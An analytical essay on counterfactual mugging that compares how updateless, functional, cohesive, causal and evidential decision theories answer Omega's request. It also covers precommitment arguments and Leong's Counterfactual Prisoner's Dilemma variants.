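Like Omega, Bob doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Suppose he recognizes Alice's policy with probability *r*, and otherwise says 1/2 whenever she hides her card. If she shows low cards and hides high ones, her expected loss is 0.5 × (*r* × $1 + (1 − *r*) × $0.25). This is more than the $0.25 she would lose by always hiding her card if *r* is above one third. If *r* is below one third, she should show low cards and hide high ones.

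The game is less strange than Nesov's story because nobody hands out money for odd reasons, and the problem is familiar to anyone who has tried to keep a secret. If you deny a rumour whenever it is false, your silence confirms it when it is true. People who keep such secrets usually expect to face the same listeners again, which gives them an ordinary reason to stay silent even when a rumour is false. Alice has no such reason when she holds a low card, because she plays only once.

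### What would change if you followed another policy

The formula doesn't specify *M*(*f*, *E*). To use the formula, you have to know what would have happened if you had followed a policy that you may not follow. In counterfactual mugging the policy plainly doesn't affect the coin, so the only doubt is whether it affects Omega's prediction. Theories that rank policies by the prior can still disagree about that.

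Dai's post treats the agent as a computer program, *S*, that receives an input and returns an output. The world is another program, which runs *S* inside it. For the mugging, Dai writes a short world program in which the agent starts with $100. Dai's version makes the request after heads, but the sides are swapped here to match Nesov's story. After tails, the world program runs *S* on the input "tails" and takes away $100 if *S* returns "give $100". After heads, it runs Omega's prediction of what *S* would return on the input "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". If *S* gives the money, its balance is $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way.

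Omega's prediction varies with the choice because both depend on the output of one program on one input. The timing of the prediction doesn't matter, just as it didn't for Yudkowsky's two calculators. But *S* must work out how a prediction made by different code would change with *S*'s output. Dai assigns this task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and says that how to build one is an open problem.

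*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes one attempt to do without the intuition. The agent goes through the possible results from best to worst, looking for a mathematical proof that some policy would lead to each one, and adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. In the mugging, the results are expected values, and the highest is $4,950. Omega is assumed to predict perfectly, so the agent can prove that paying leads to this value, and it pays.

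In ordinary logic, however, a false statement implies every statement. Suppose a program can answer "High", "Med" or "Low", worth 3, 2 and 1, and always answers "Low". One can prove that it does not answer "Med", and hence that if it did, it would get 3. The procedure may then select "Med" as the best choice. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that there is not yet a satisfactory account of such impossible suppositions. This gap matters little in Nesov's case, because the story specifies how the prediction varies, but it matters more for anyone who wants a rule that works in every case.

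Dai's original rule also differs slightly from McAllister's four steps, because it chooses an output only for the input the agent has received. Imagine two copies of an agent, labelled 1 and 2, who each win $10 if they press different buttons. Copy 1 can't tell which button is better without guessing what copy 2 will press, and copy 2 has the same problem. Choosing a whole policy, such as "left if I am 1, right if I am 2", solves the problem, provided that both copies choose the same policy. McAllister cites a later post in which Dai fixed the rule along these lines. Counterfactual mugging has only one input to decide about, so both forms of UDT recommend paying.

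### Cohesive decision theory

Christopher Meacham reached a similar rule from academic philosophy. Meacham calls it cohesive decision theory, and it ranks comprehensive strategies by

CoEU(*CS*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *CS*) × *iu*(*w*)

Here *CS* is the supposition that you follow a given strategy throughout, and *ic* and *iu* are your initial probabilities and utilities. You perform the act that the best strategy prescribes for your present situation. This doesn't require an earlier plan or special willpower. Evidence can still affect what you should do, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for people with different beliefs.

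Meacham leaves open how to read the colon in *ic*(*w* : *CS*). On the evidential reading, the expression is the initial probability of *w* given that you follow the strategy. Being a payer is good evidence that Omega will predict payment, so this version assigns paying an expected value of $4,950 and recommends it. By the same reasoning, it recommends leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Meacham lists among the rule's counterintuitive results.

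On the causal reading, the timing of the prediction matters. Meacham describes the rule as doing whatever you would have bound yourself to do if you could. If Omega studies you as an adult, a strategy you had bound yourself to from the start would have helped cause what Omega found, so under the causal version you pay. If Omega made its prediction before you were born, nothing you could have done would have affected it, so you refuse, even though the causal version uses the prior. The reason is the same as for CDT when the coin is covered, namely that being a payer costs $50 on average, whatever Omega predicted.

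So ranking policies by the prior favors paying in every version of the story only if the prediction varies with the policy. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly treat UDT as a combination of choosing policies and taking the output of the decision algorithm as the thing that varies.

The evidential version and UDT can also recommend different policies. Suppose Omega ignores how you reason and, after heads, rewards everyone who has a certain gene. People who pay have the gene more often than people who refuse. If that correlation is all you know, following the policy of paying is evidence of a reward, and evidential cohesive decision theory may recommend it. Under UDT, the gene does not vary with the output of your algorithm, so paying only costs you money.

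Meacham has a second formula for people who are unsure what their initial probabilities were. It calculates each strategy's value under every set of initial probabilities you might have had, using your present utilities, and takes a weighted average of the results. If you think there is a 70% chance that you started with even odds on heads and a 30% chance that you started certain of tails, paying is worth 0.7 × $4,950 − 0.3 × $100 = $3,435. The calculation still uses initial beliefs, but the weights come from your present beliefs about what those were.

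### Does functional decision theory update?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017. Counterfactual mugging is not among the nine dilemmas they number, so its answer has to come from their formal rule. They write CDT as choosing the act *a* with the highest value of

E(*V* | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

and FDT as choosing the *a* with the highest value of

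E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*V* is utility, *x* is what the agent has observed, *P* is its probability distribution, and *G* is a graph of what depends on what. "Do" means setting a variable to a value and changing whatever depends on it. CDT sets the physical act, while FDT sets the output of the agent's decision function for the input *x*.

Unlike the FDT formula, the CDT formula also contains the condition OBS = *x*, which restricts the calculation to cases where the agent has seen what it actually saw. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an FDT agent instead responds to an observation by changing which variable it sets. If it sees a full box, it asks what would happen if its function returned each act for the input "full", and it considers every case that was possible under *P*.

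Their treatment of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes confirms this reading, although one of the formulas there does include the condition OBS = full. With that condition in force, the box would be full in every case the agent considered, and taking both would win by $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. The arithmetic that follows ignores it. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and an agent who takes both boxes when box B is empty, the calculation is

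take one when full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

take both when full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

These totals include cases in which the agent sees an empty box, though in fact she is looking at a full one.

The mugging works the same way. You set the output for the input "tails". If you set it to "pay", Omega's prediction changes to match, the coin's odds stay even, and the expected value is $4,950. If you set it to "refuse", the expected value is $0. FDT as published therefore recommends paying.

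FDT does not always pay, because Yudkowsky and Soares allow the agent's model of the world, *P*, to be a distribution "updated on her observations thus far". If *P* already includes the news that the coin landed tails, heads has probability zero before the calculation starts, so paying is worth −$100 and FDT refuses. Suppose you watched the coin land on Monday, without knowing that it mattered, and Omega explained the game on Tuesday. You would keep your money if you had updated on Monday and treated only Tuesday's conversation as the input *x*, but you would pay if you had kept Monday's observation as part of the input.

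The evidence suggests that paying is the intended answer. In the worked examples, what the agent sees within a dilemma always enters as *x*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that in their preferred form of FDT the agent chooses a policy. When discussing blackmail, they also accept that an agent who chooses by these calculations may do badly in the situation she actually sees herself in. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) likewise gives a formula with no term for observations, and calls FDT a generalisation of Dai's theory.

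| Theory | What the agent chooses | What makes the prediction vary | Answer to Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT | An output for one input or, in the repaired form, a policy | It depends on the output of the same algorithm | Pay |
| FDT | An output for one input or, in the preferred form, a policy | It depends on the output of the same function | Pay, unless *P* already includes tails |
| Cohesive, evidential | A strategy for every decision | Following the strategy is evidence about it | Pay |
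| Cohesive, causal | A strategy for every decision | Binding yourself to the strategy could have caused it | Pay, unless the prediction came too early |

TDT, as the previous section interpreted it, also lets Omega's prediction vary with the output of the decision computation. A TDT agent refuses to pay only because it holds the coin fixed at tails. For Nesov's case, the change from TDT to FDT that matters is that FDT doesn't condition on what the agent has observed.

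### Does choosing a policy ever do worse?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent who chooses a policy outperforms one who chooses after updating whenever the two methods recommend different acts. A policy chooser can always imitate an updater, because whatever the updater would do after each possible observation is itself a policy. That policy is on the list at step 1, so the policy that comes out best at step 3 can't have a lower value. The updater can't always do the reverse, because it has no reason to pay once it has seen tails.

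This is correct as a claim about expected utility calculated from the prior. In the mugging, *u* is the policy of refusing, which is worth $0, and the best policy, paying, is worth $4,950. If the calculation is made after tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so refusing is better by the measure the updater uses. The policy chooser also does worse than the updater half the time, when the coin lands tails and she loses $100.

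If Omega never errs, a follower of EDT who has not yet seen the coin would pay nearly $4,950 to answer without seeing it, because she expects to refuse if she sees tails. That amount is what updating costs her, judged from before she sees the coin. Someone who has chosen a policy has no reason to pay, because she will do the same thing whether she looks or not.

The comparison also assumes that the world responds only to the policy you follow. If Omega fined people for choosing policies from the prior, whatever they then did, updaters would be better off. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, arguing that no decision theory is safe from someone who punishes people for using it. Nesov's Omega is fair in their sense because it responds only to whether you would pay.

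You also have to carry the policy out, and its calculated value can be higher than what you will get by trying to follow it. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the company at her local bar but believes that she will drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink once she is there. Ordinary decision theory takes her weakness into account and recommends staying home. This problem doesn't arise in Nesov's case, because the payer has only one thing to do.

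Defenders of policy selection often point to its results. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, grants that when the boxes are transparent, people who take only one mostly end up far richer. The critic still considers taking both rational, while Yudkowsky and Soares judge a way of deciding by how well its users fare.

The payer has a harder time defending her choice by its results than the one-boxer in Newcomb's problem, who can show you her million. If 1,000 payers faced Omega, about 500 would collect $10,000 each and about 500 would lose $100, and you could point to the first group. But Nesov's story has one person and one coin toss, which landed tails, so nobody has become rich by being willing to pay. The payer's expected gain of $4,950 is only an average over two outcomes, one of which did not happen.

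Meacham considers someone who asks why she should do what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities instead of her current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility by her current probabilities, she has assumed the theory under dispute. The reply is fair, but a refuser can make the same objection to a payer who appeals to the $4,950, since the payer has assumed that the prior is the right measure. Meacham judges such a rule by how well its answers match intuition. This test favours the rule in cases where nearly everyone agrees that ordinary decision theory leads to disaster. Counterfactual mugging is a poor case for the test, because many people's intuition is to keep the $100.

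## What you would have promised in advance

People who disagree about whether to pay Omega mostly agree that if you had heard of the game before the toss, you should have bound yourself to pay. The precommitment argument uses this agreement to show that you should pay even if you made no commitment.

1. If you had known about the game before the toss, you should have bound yourself to pay after tails.
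2. You value the same things now as you would have then.
3. If you should have bound yourself to do something in the situation you are now in, and your values have not changed, then you should do it now.
4. So you should pay.

The first premise rests on the expected gain of $4,950, and hardly anyone disputes it as long as Omega makes its prediction after you bind yourself. The second premise rules out cases in which you have good reason to abandon an earlier plan. For example, Meacham imagines someone who cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. She might like to bind her later self to charity, but it's hard to see why her later self should comply. In Nesov's case, by contrast, you want money both before and after the toss.

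You have also learned that the coin landed tails, but the promise was about what to do in that case. In a 2019 LessWrong discussion, a defender of paying compared this to going to the grocery store. You might set out and turn back on learning that the store is closed. But it would be strange to decide to go even if it's closed, and then turn back because it's closed. Someone who would have promised to pay after tails, but refuses on learning that the coin landed tails, seems to be doing the same thing.

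The third premise takes the argument from what you would have done to what you should do. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni quotes a question in its favor from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the desert, Parfit's hitchhiker would be willing to set up a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay. If he would do that to make himself pay, why not just pay without the bomb? DiGiovanni replies by imagining that your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in the city with the driver, who is too frail to hurt anyone. The driver demands that your mother burn $5. She has no reason to, because you are already safe. According to DiGiovanni, once you reach the city, you are in the same position as your mother. The bomb would have been useful only because it would have been in place when the driver judged you.

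### Agents who cannot bind themselves

A refuser can admit that a contract would have improved her prospects, and blame the lack of one rather than her way of deciding. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) defends ordinary decision theory this way, using cases without a predictor. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. If Eve takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, and expulsion is worth −10.

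Suppose Eve can't bind herself and is sure that taking one piece won't affect what she does about the others. If she is going to take only finitely many other pieces, she can take the first one and stay in the Garden. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway. Either way she gains 1/2 by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with

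1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … − 10 = −9

She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and almost 1 if she had stopped after a hundred. Planning to stop after a hundred doesn't help, because when Satan offers the next piece she still does better by taking it.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve should take every piece. They make this easier to believe by replacing her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so she should advise taking piece 37. If Eve could bind herself at the start, causal decision theory (CDT) would let her commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people in her position are liable to suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

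Meacham turns this defence into a general rule, the Binding Principle. Under it, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. A refuser could use this principle to answer the charge that her way of deciding had worse prospects before the toss, since she would have signed a contract if she had had the chance.

But Meacham rejects the principle, because someone who has the option to bind herself faces a different decision problem. He compares this to the case of a man who must go to Damascus or Aleppo, knowing that Death has predicted which city he will choose and is waiting there. If the man could choose by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, he would have a 50% chance of surviving. That is a good reason to want a coin, but it doesn't excuse bad advice to a man who has none. Meacham accepts that a result doesn't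 count against a theory if every theory would lead to it without binding. Eve's expulsion doesn't meet this condition, because cohesive decision theory allows her to stop.

Meacham's reply weakens the refuser's excuse, but it also weakens the argument for paying. If the version with a contract is a different problem from the version without one, then what you should do in the first doesn't settle what you should do in the second. The third premise applies the answer from the first to the second.

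Eve's case is also worse than the refuser's. Eve ends up with −9 when she could have had nearly 1, and she would agree at every stage that this is bad. After tails, the refuser has $0, whereas paying would have left her with −$100. She does worse than a payer only on an average that includes heads.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, gives another reason to doubt the third premise. He says that someone who binds herself to one-boxing turns her future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without deciding anything. A rational person might therefore end up taking one box even though nobody could rationally decide to take it. Similarly, someone under a binding contract hands Omega the $100 because she has no real alternative. You have an alternative, so you can learn little from her example about which option to choose.

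### Plans, dispositions and resolutions

Two philosophers had already defended principles close to the third premise. In the 1980s David Gauthier held that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if you can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other, and that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates the proposal in terms of plans. If following a plan maximised expected utility at some earlier time, you should perform the act it prescribes now.

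Greene objects that this does not specify the earlier time. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to take one box if you judge before the prediction, and both if you judge afterwards. In counterfactual mugging, the best plan depends on whether you judge before or after you learn the result of the coin toss. But Nesov's victim learns about the game and the result together, so she could never have judged the plan without knowing that the coin had landed tails.

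Gauthier later adopted a narrower rule. As Greene reports it, you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. Under this rule the hitchhiker should pay, because without the plan he would have died in the desert. Someone who had planned to pay Omega should refuse after tails, because paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never made the plan.

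Timing matters in Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice because the theory requires an actual resolution. A resolute chooser works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later does so even if another act has become more attractive. If she hears about Omega's game before the toss, she resolves to pay and does so after tails. If she first hears about it when Omega asks for the money, she has made no resolution, so she refuses, as an ordinary follower of CDT would. Greene makes the same criticism about Newcomb's problem, where people usually learn of the prediction only when they have to choose.

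So McClennen's theory supports paying only if you had some warning, and the third premise holds only if a hypothetical promise counts as much as a real one. That is hard to accept as a general rule. If you would have promised to help a friend move house but she never asked, you haven't broken your word by staying home.

### Judging theories by their success

The payer can argue, without mentioning promises, that people who decide as she does tend to do better. Greene has worked out in detail what such a claim means. In a drug trial, researchers vary the treatment and see who recovers. To test ways of deciding, you also have to choose what to vary, and Greene thinks this choice explains much of the disagreement about Newcomb's problem. If you vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more. If you vary the decision theory people use, starting before Omega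 makes its prediction, those with a one-boxing theory usually get $1,000,000 and the others usually get $1,000. The same is true with transparent boxes.

Greene prefers to vary the theory. False beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, but it would be odd if being rational did too. Once we remove the other differences, the people who do best should be the most rational.

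It's unclear what this test implies about counterfactual mugging. If half the people in the trial get heads, those whose theory tells them to pay do better on average. But Greene's trials are supposed to match what the person deciding knows, and you know that your coin landed tails. If everyone in the trial gets tails, those who pay lose $100 each and those who refuse lose nothing.

With transparent boxes, you know the million is there, just as you know here that the coin landed tails. But the theory you follow helped put the million there, so a test of theories has to let the contents of the box vary. Your theory had no effect on the coin. You could treat tails as bad luck and average over both outcomes, but a refuser would say that tails is now a fact about her situation. Payers therefore do better only if the test includes people who got heads, and the two sides disagree about whether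 those people matter.

Greene also limits the test to predictions that a person's decision theory could have influenced. If Omega made its prediction before you were born, comparing outcomes would measure how good something was at producing agents rather than how rationally those agents decide.

Schwarz doubts that one-boxers do better in general, even before anyone knows which problem they will face. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if you would take two boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. We can imagine a similar rival to Omega who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega's request. A payer gains $4,950 on average from each game with Omega, while a refuser gains $10,000 from each meeting with the rival. Becoming a payer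 in advance is worthwhile only if you are more than about twice as likely to meet Omega as its rival.

A reader replied to Schwarz that vengeful demons are rare but situations like Newcomb's problem are common, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and their reputation, so ordinary cases of trust may not have the structure of Newcomb's problem. In Nesov's story you can ignore the rival because you have learned that you are dealing with Omega, but you learned at the same moment that the coin landed tails. The payer has to explain why she should use the first fact, but not the second, to choose her policy.

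### Whether your earlier self has any authority

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends a view that would undermine the third premise. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. Hedden holds that the relation between two time-slices of one person matters no more to rationality than the relation between two different people. On this view, what you ought to believe now does not depend directly on what you believed earlier. Your opinions about your own beliefs at other times should play the same role as your opinions about other people's beliefs.

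He supports this with a story about a teleporter that destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original traveller. Hedden thinks we can use each copy's evidence to work out what she should believe, without settling that question. If he is right, what rationality requires of you does not depend on who you used to be.

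Hedden's paper is about belief, but DiGiovanni applies the idea to choices. Your self before the toss and your self after it are two decision-makers who mostly share the same values but have different evidence. The earlier self can bind the later one if she has the means. Merely intending that the later self will pay does not bind her, just as announcing your support for a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it. According to *Aggregating utility across time*, treating your future self like another agent is the most popular answer to how you should think about your later choices.

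On this view, a promise your earlier self would have made doesn't bind you now. Hedden even rejects conditionalisation, the rule for updating beliefs, because it ties your present beliefs to your past ones. But this doesn't help the payer, because Hedden's replacement rule bases your beliefs on your present evidence, which shows that the coin landed tails.

But Hedden's view does not rule out every argument for paying. Meacham's preferred prior is the set of probabilities you ought to have if you had no evidence, whether or not you ever had them. You can argue for following the best policy by that prior without appealing to an earlier self or a promise. To reject this argument, DiGiovanni needs a further claim, that success is judged by what you know when you act. The refuser accepts this claim, but Hedden's two principles don't require it.

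### Rewriting yourself

An agent that can change how it decides can bind itself especially strongly. Suppose a follower of CDT learns on Monday that Omega will examine her on Tuesday to make its prediction, and that she will see the coin on Wednesday. On Monday she can rewrite herself so that she will pay if the coin shows tails. Doing so will cause Omega to predict that she will pay, so the rewriting is worth $4,950 to her on Monday, and under CDT she should do it if it costs less than that.

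Now suppose Omega examined her on Sunday, so nothing she does on Monday can change its prediction. If she rewrites herself, she will lose $100 after tails and gain nothing after heads, so the change has an expected value of −$50. Under CDT, she should stay as she is. An agent that starts with CDT and can rewrite itself will therefore pay only those Omegas whose predictions the rewriting could have influenced.

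This contradicts the defender of paying in the LessWrong discussion, who claims that followers of CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT) will arrive at updateless decision theory (UDT) if they evaluate future choices by their present expectations. For CDT, the claim holds only if Omega makes its prediction after the follower rewrites herself. EDT comes closer to UDT. A follower of EDT who hasn't yet seen the coin would rewrite herself on Monday even if Omega had examined her on Sunday, because becoming a payer would be evidence that Omega had predicted it.

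None of this helps someone who first hears about the game after the coin has landed tails. She already knows she won't get the $10,000, so becoming an agent that pays this Omega is worth −$100 by both CDT and EDT. She can keep her $100 and still become someone who pays in future games.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* considers someone who isn't yet sure about being updateless but resolves that, if she ever decides in favour of it, she will judge policies by today's prior instead of the one she has by then. When she does decide, she might reason that at fifteen she would have made the same resolution about a still earlier prior if she had known about the idea. Nothing prevents her from adopting that earlier prior. A person facing Omega could likewise decide to act on the probabilities she had yesterday. But she would need a reason to do so, and the expected gain from heads is a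 reason only if she has already stopped judging by what she knows now.

DiGiovanni accepts that it can be sensible to convince yourself in advance that being updateless is rational, but worries that people may mistake an intention for a commitment. If you could still change your mind after seeing tails, a good predictor would have foreseen that, and you may not get the benefits you expected.

### The charge of circularity

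The 2019 discussion on LessWrong began with someone asking why a person who had made no commitment should pay. The questioner accused the payer of arguing in a circle. The payer argues that the heads branch should count in your decision because people who count it do better on average. But that average includes the heads branch. If you leave that branch out, people who count it end up $100 worse off, so the argument assumes its conclusion.

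The defender of paying replied that the refuser reasons in a circle too. The refuser says that heads doesn't matter because you know it didn't happen. That is a reason to ignore heads only if you should judge your options after updating, which the defender denies. If you judge each act by its expected value in the situation where you perform it, you will conclude that the best rule is to maximise expected value in each situation. Any decision theory can approve of itself in this way.

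The defender also argued for judging the choice from before the toss, because we study decision theory to guide our future choices. When you think about counterfactual mugging now, you aren't facing Omega and don't know how any coin will land, so being a payer is the better policy. The story also needs both results to be possible, because if heads had never been possible, Omega would just be a stranger asking for $100.

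The questioner answered that the story requires only that the coin could have landed heads, which does not show that this possibility should affect your choice now. Thinking ahead is useful for future muggings, and the questioner had no objection to committing to pay in those, but the question was about a person who had not thought ahead. The defender conceded that an agent in a truly isolated case has had no chance to learn and that any behaviour from it is reasonable. The defender insisted only that an agent should not go on refusing forever.

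The questioner also admitted to having no argument from first principles for counting only the branch that happened, and started there because most people do. So the refuser can say that the burden of proof is on the payer, but she hasn't proved her own view.

Whichever side is right, UDT recommends the same act after tails whether you consult it before or after the toss, while CDT and EDT can recommend becoming a payer before the toss and refusing after it. Meacham calls a theory self-recommending if, by its own standard, the choices its followers make are among the best, and considers this a good feature. But a self-recommending theory can still give bad advice. A rule of always refusing, for example, would be self-recommending if its standard were simply to refuse. And if Hedden is right that your past self has no special authority over you, it's unclear why a theory should have to give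 the same advice before and after you learn something.

The questioner did eventually accept paying, but because of a related case in which people who refuse end up with less than people who pay, whichever way the coin lands.

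## Versions in which refusers lose on either result

Chris Leong asked the question, and the related case is the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Leong and the forum user cousin_it each thought of it during that discussion, in December 2019. Cousin_it had first objected that Leong wanted an impossible argument, one that would persuade someone who doesn't care about the people they might have been to start caring. The new case doesn't depend on such concern, because someone who cares only about the money they actually receive gets less by refusing, whichever way the coin lands.

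According to LessWrong's entry, Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks you for $100, whether the coin shows heads or tails. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid if told the opposite result. Omega is never wrong, and it makes its prediction before you decide. You can pay or refuse after each result, so you have four possible policies.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
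|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both results | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent. Here the two players are you after heads and you after tails. If the coin lands tails and you would have paid after heads, refusing gets you $10,000 and paying gets you $9,900. If you would have refused after heads, refusing gets you $0 and paying costs you $100. Refusing is better by $100 in both cases, and the same is true if the coin lands heads. Yet if you refuse on both results you get nothing, when paying on both would have got you $9,900. The two players can't make a deal, because only one of them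 ever exists.

In Nesov's case the refuser could say that she was $100 richer than a payer in the only world there is, but here she can't. If Omega is always right, then among people who all saw tails, those who always pay leave with $9,900 each and those who never pay leave with nothing. If Omega is right with probability *r*, people who always pay average *r* × $10,000 − $100 and people who never pay average (1 − *r*) × $10,000. Payers do better when *r* is above 0.505, the same threshold as in Nesov's case, but here they do better even among people whose coins landed the same way.

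Some readers tried to get the full $10,000. One suggested refusing after tails while being someone who would have paid after heads. Leong answered that if you refuse because you have updated on tails, you would also have updated on heads and refused then. Another reader pointed out that Omega has to imagine the coin landing the other way, and might imagine it tumbling in a way no real coin could. You could then pay only if you saw the coin do that, and keep your $100 in reality. A reply closed this loophole by having Omega toss the coin out of sight.

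### Whether paying requires you to count the other result

Leong stated the refuser's objection as a rule, "Principle F". If you know a fact before you decide, that fact must hold in every course of events you compare. After tails, you compare only courses of events in which the coin lands tails. Leong thought that anyone who followed this rule would refuse in the new case on both results, and so end up poorer by her own measure. Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies instead of separate acts. Once we do that, the coin's even odds make it natural to pay Omega in Nesov's case too.

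A critic replied that you can follow Principle F and still pay. Even if the coin lands tails in every course of events you consider, Omega has still predicted what you would have done after heads, and that prediction is part of the actual world. What you do now is very good evidence about the prediction, because the way the coin fell gives you no reason to decide differently. The critic compared this to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one person, one in a room with green walls and the other in a room with blue walls. The colour distinguishes the copies but shouldn't affect what they do.

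EDT can use this evidence after updating on tails. Let *s* be the probability that you would have paid after heads, given that you pay now, and *t* the same probability given that you refuse. Then

E(*U* | pay) = *s* × $10,000 − $100

E(*U* | refuse) = *t* × $10,000

Paying is better whenever *s* − *t* is above 0.01. A commenter on Leong's 2020 follow-up, *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, made this point, saying that EDT also gets the $9,900 if your two choices are closely enough correlated, and Leong replied, "Point noted." TDT also pays if a single computation determines what you do on both results.

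UDT also pays, but for a different reason. Judged by the prior probabilities, paying after tails is worth $4,950 on average, as in Nesov's case, whatever you would do after heads. For UDT, the new case is two counterfactual muggings that share a coin. In recommending that you pay after tails, EDT counts the $10,000 you are about to receive, while UDT counts the $10,000 you would have received after heads.

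In Nesov's original mugging, you receive nothing after tails, so EDT's reason for paying disappears and only UDT's remains. You can consistently pay in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma and refuse in the original mugging. The commenter expected people who do this to explain that paying is "guaranteed better even in this branch", which doesn't require caring about any other branch. Leong agreed that paying in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't commit you to paying in the original mugging, and classed the dilemma as all-upside, a term from *Two Types of Updatelessness*.

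Leong at first resisted the appeal to correlation and preferred to treat your choices after heads and after tails as independent. If you used everything you know about how you decide, you might work out what you were going to do and have no other option to compare it with, so Leong proposed ignoring that knowledge when comparing options. But you can know that two of your choices will match without knowing what either will be, just as you can know that two calculators will agree before you have done the sum. Leong eventually accepted this and told the critic, "you are correct". Leong also admitted that Principle F leads to refusal only if you also assume that the two choices are independent. A refuser who wants the $9,900 can drop that assumption and keep the principle.

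### Asking for different amounts

Along with the concession, Leong proposed a repair. Suppose Omega asks for $100 after heads but $200 after tails. Someone who always pays now gets $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails, and someone who never pays still gets nothing. Because the two requests differ, a person who decides consistently might agree to one and refuse the other. Leong suspects you would then have to compare whole policies to see that you should pay.

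An extra $100 is too small to have this effect. After tails, EDT now recommends paying if paying raises the probability that you would have paid after heads by more than two percentage points, up from one. Few people who would give up $100 for the sake of $10,000 would refuse to give up $200.

A larger difference might work. If Omega asked for $9,000 after tails, paying would have to raise that probability by more than 90 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone unsure how closely her two choices were linked might then refuse. If she also refused after heads, she would get nothing on either result, although always paying would have earned her at least $1,000. So there may well be versions in which a follower of EDT loses whichever way the coin lands.

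But Leong also needs the link between the two choices, because it was the reason for thinking that someone who refuses after tails would also have refused after heads. If the different amounts made the choices independent, refusing after tails would not be evidence of what you would have done after heads, and it would save you $200. Someone who would pay $100 after heads but refuses to pay $200 after tails collects $10,000 when the coin lands tails.

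Even a version that defeated EDT would support only the limited rule that you shouldn't follow a policy if another one does better on every result. In Nesov's case, neither policy does better on both results. Leong rejects any exception for cases like the prisoner's dilemma as "an unprincipled fudge". That seems too harsh, because you can see that $9,900 on both results is better than $0 on both without knowing how likely heads was. Nesov's case does require the odds, and the refuser stops using the old ones once the coin has landed. Leong elsewhere accepts that the new case isn't enough to justify averaging over branches, but saw no obvious position in between.

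One reader sketched such a position, in which you give some weight to branches you have ruled out, but less the further back they split off. If tails has a weight of 1 and heads a weight of *w*, paying is worth *w* × $10,000 − $100, so you should pay as long as *w* is above 1%. The reader didn't argue for any particular weight, though, and a refuser can set hers at zero.

### One dollar against a million

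In 2026 Leong published a new version, *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, which replaces the reward with a threat and spells out the order of events:

1. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin.
2. It predicts what you would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope.
3. It explains the whole arrangement to you, including how the coin landed.
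4. It asks you for $1.
5. You decide.
6. It opens the envelope. If it predicted that you would have refused, it does $1 million worth of damage to you.

Whichever result comes up, you lose $1 if you always pay and $1,000,000 if you never pay. If you would pay on only one result, you lose $1,000,001 when that result comes up and nothing otherwise. Leong is criticizing the habit of no longer caring about worlds in which you would have observed something else. Garrabrant believes every argument for utility theory assumes this habit. Someone who has it will let her other possible self suffer a huge loss to save a dollar, and her other self will do the same to her.

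A commenter objected that the first version offers you a bribe, while the version with the threat extorts money from you. The commenter understood Yudkowsky to think that you should go along with bribes but not with extortion, because paying extortionists encourages more extortion. Leong replied by stipulating that nobody will ever find out, that you can't discourage Omega and that it will never do this again. These conditions remove that incentive to refuse, but the original version didn't need them.

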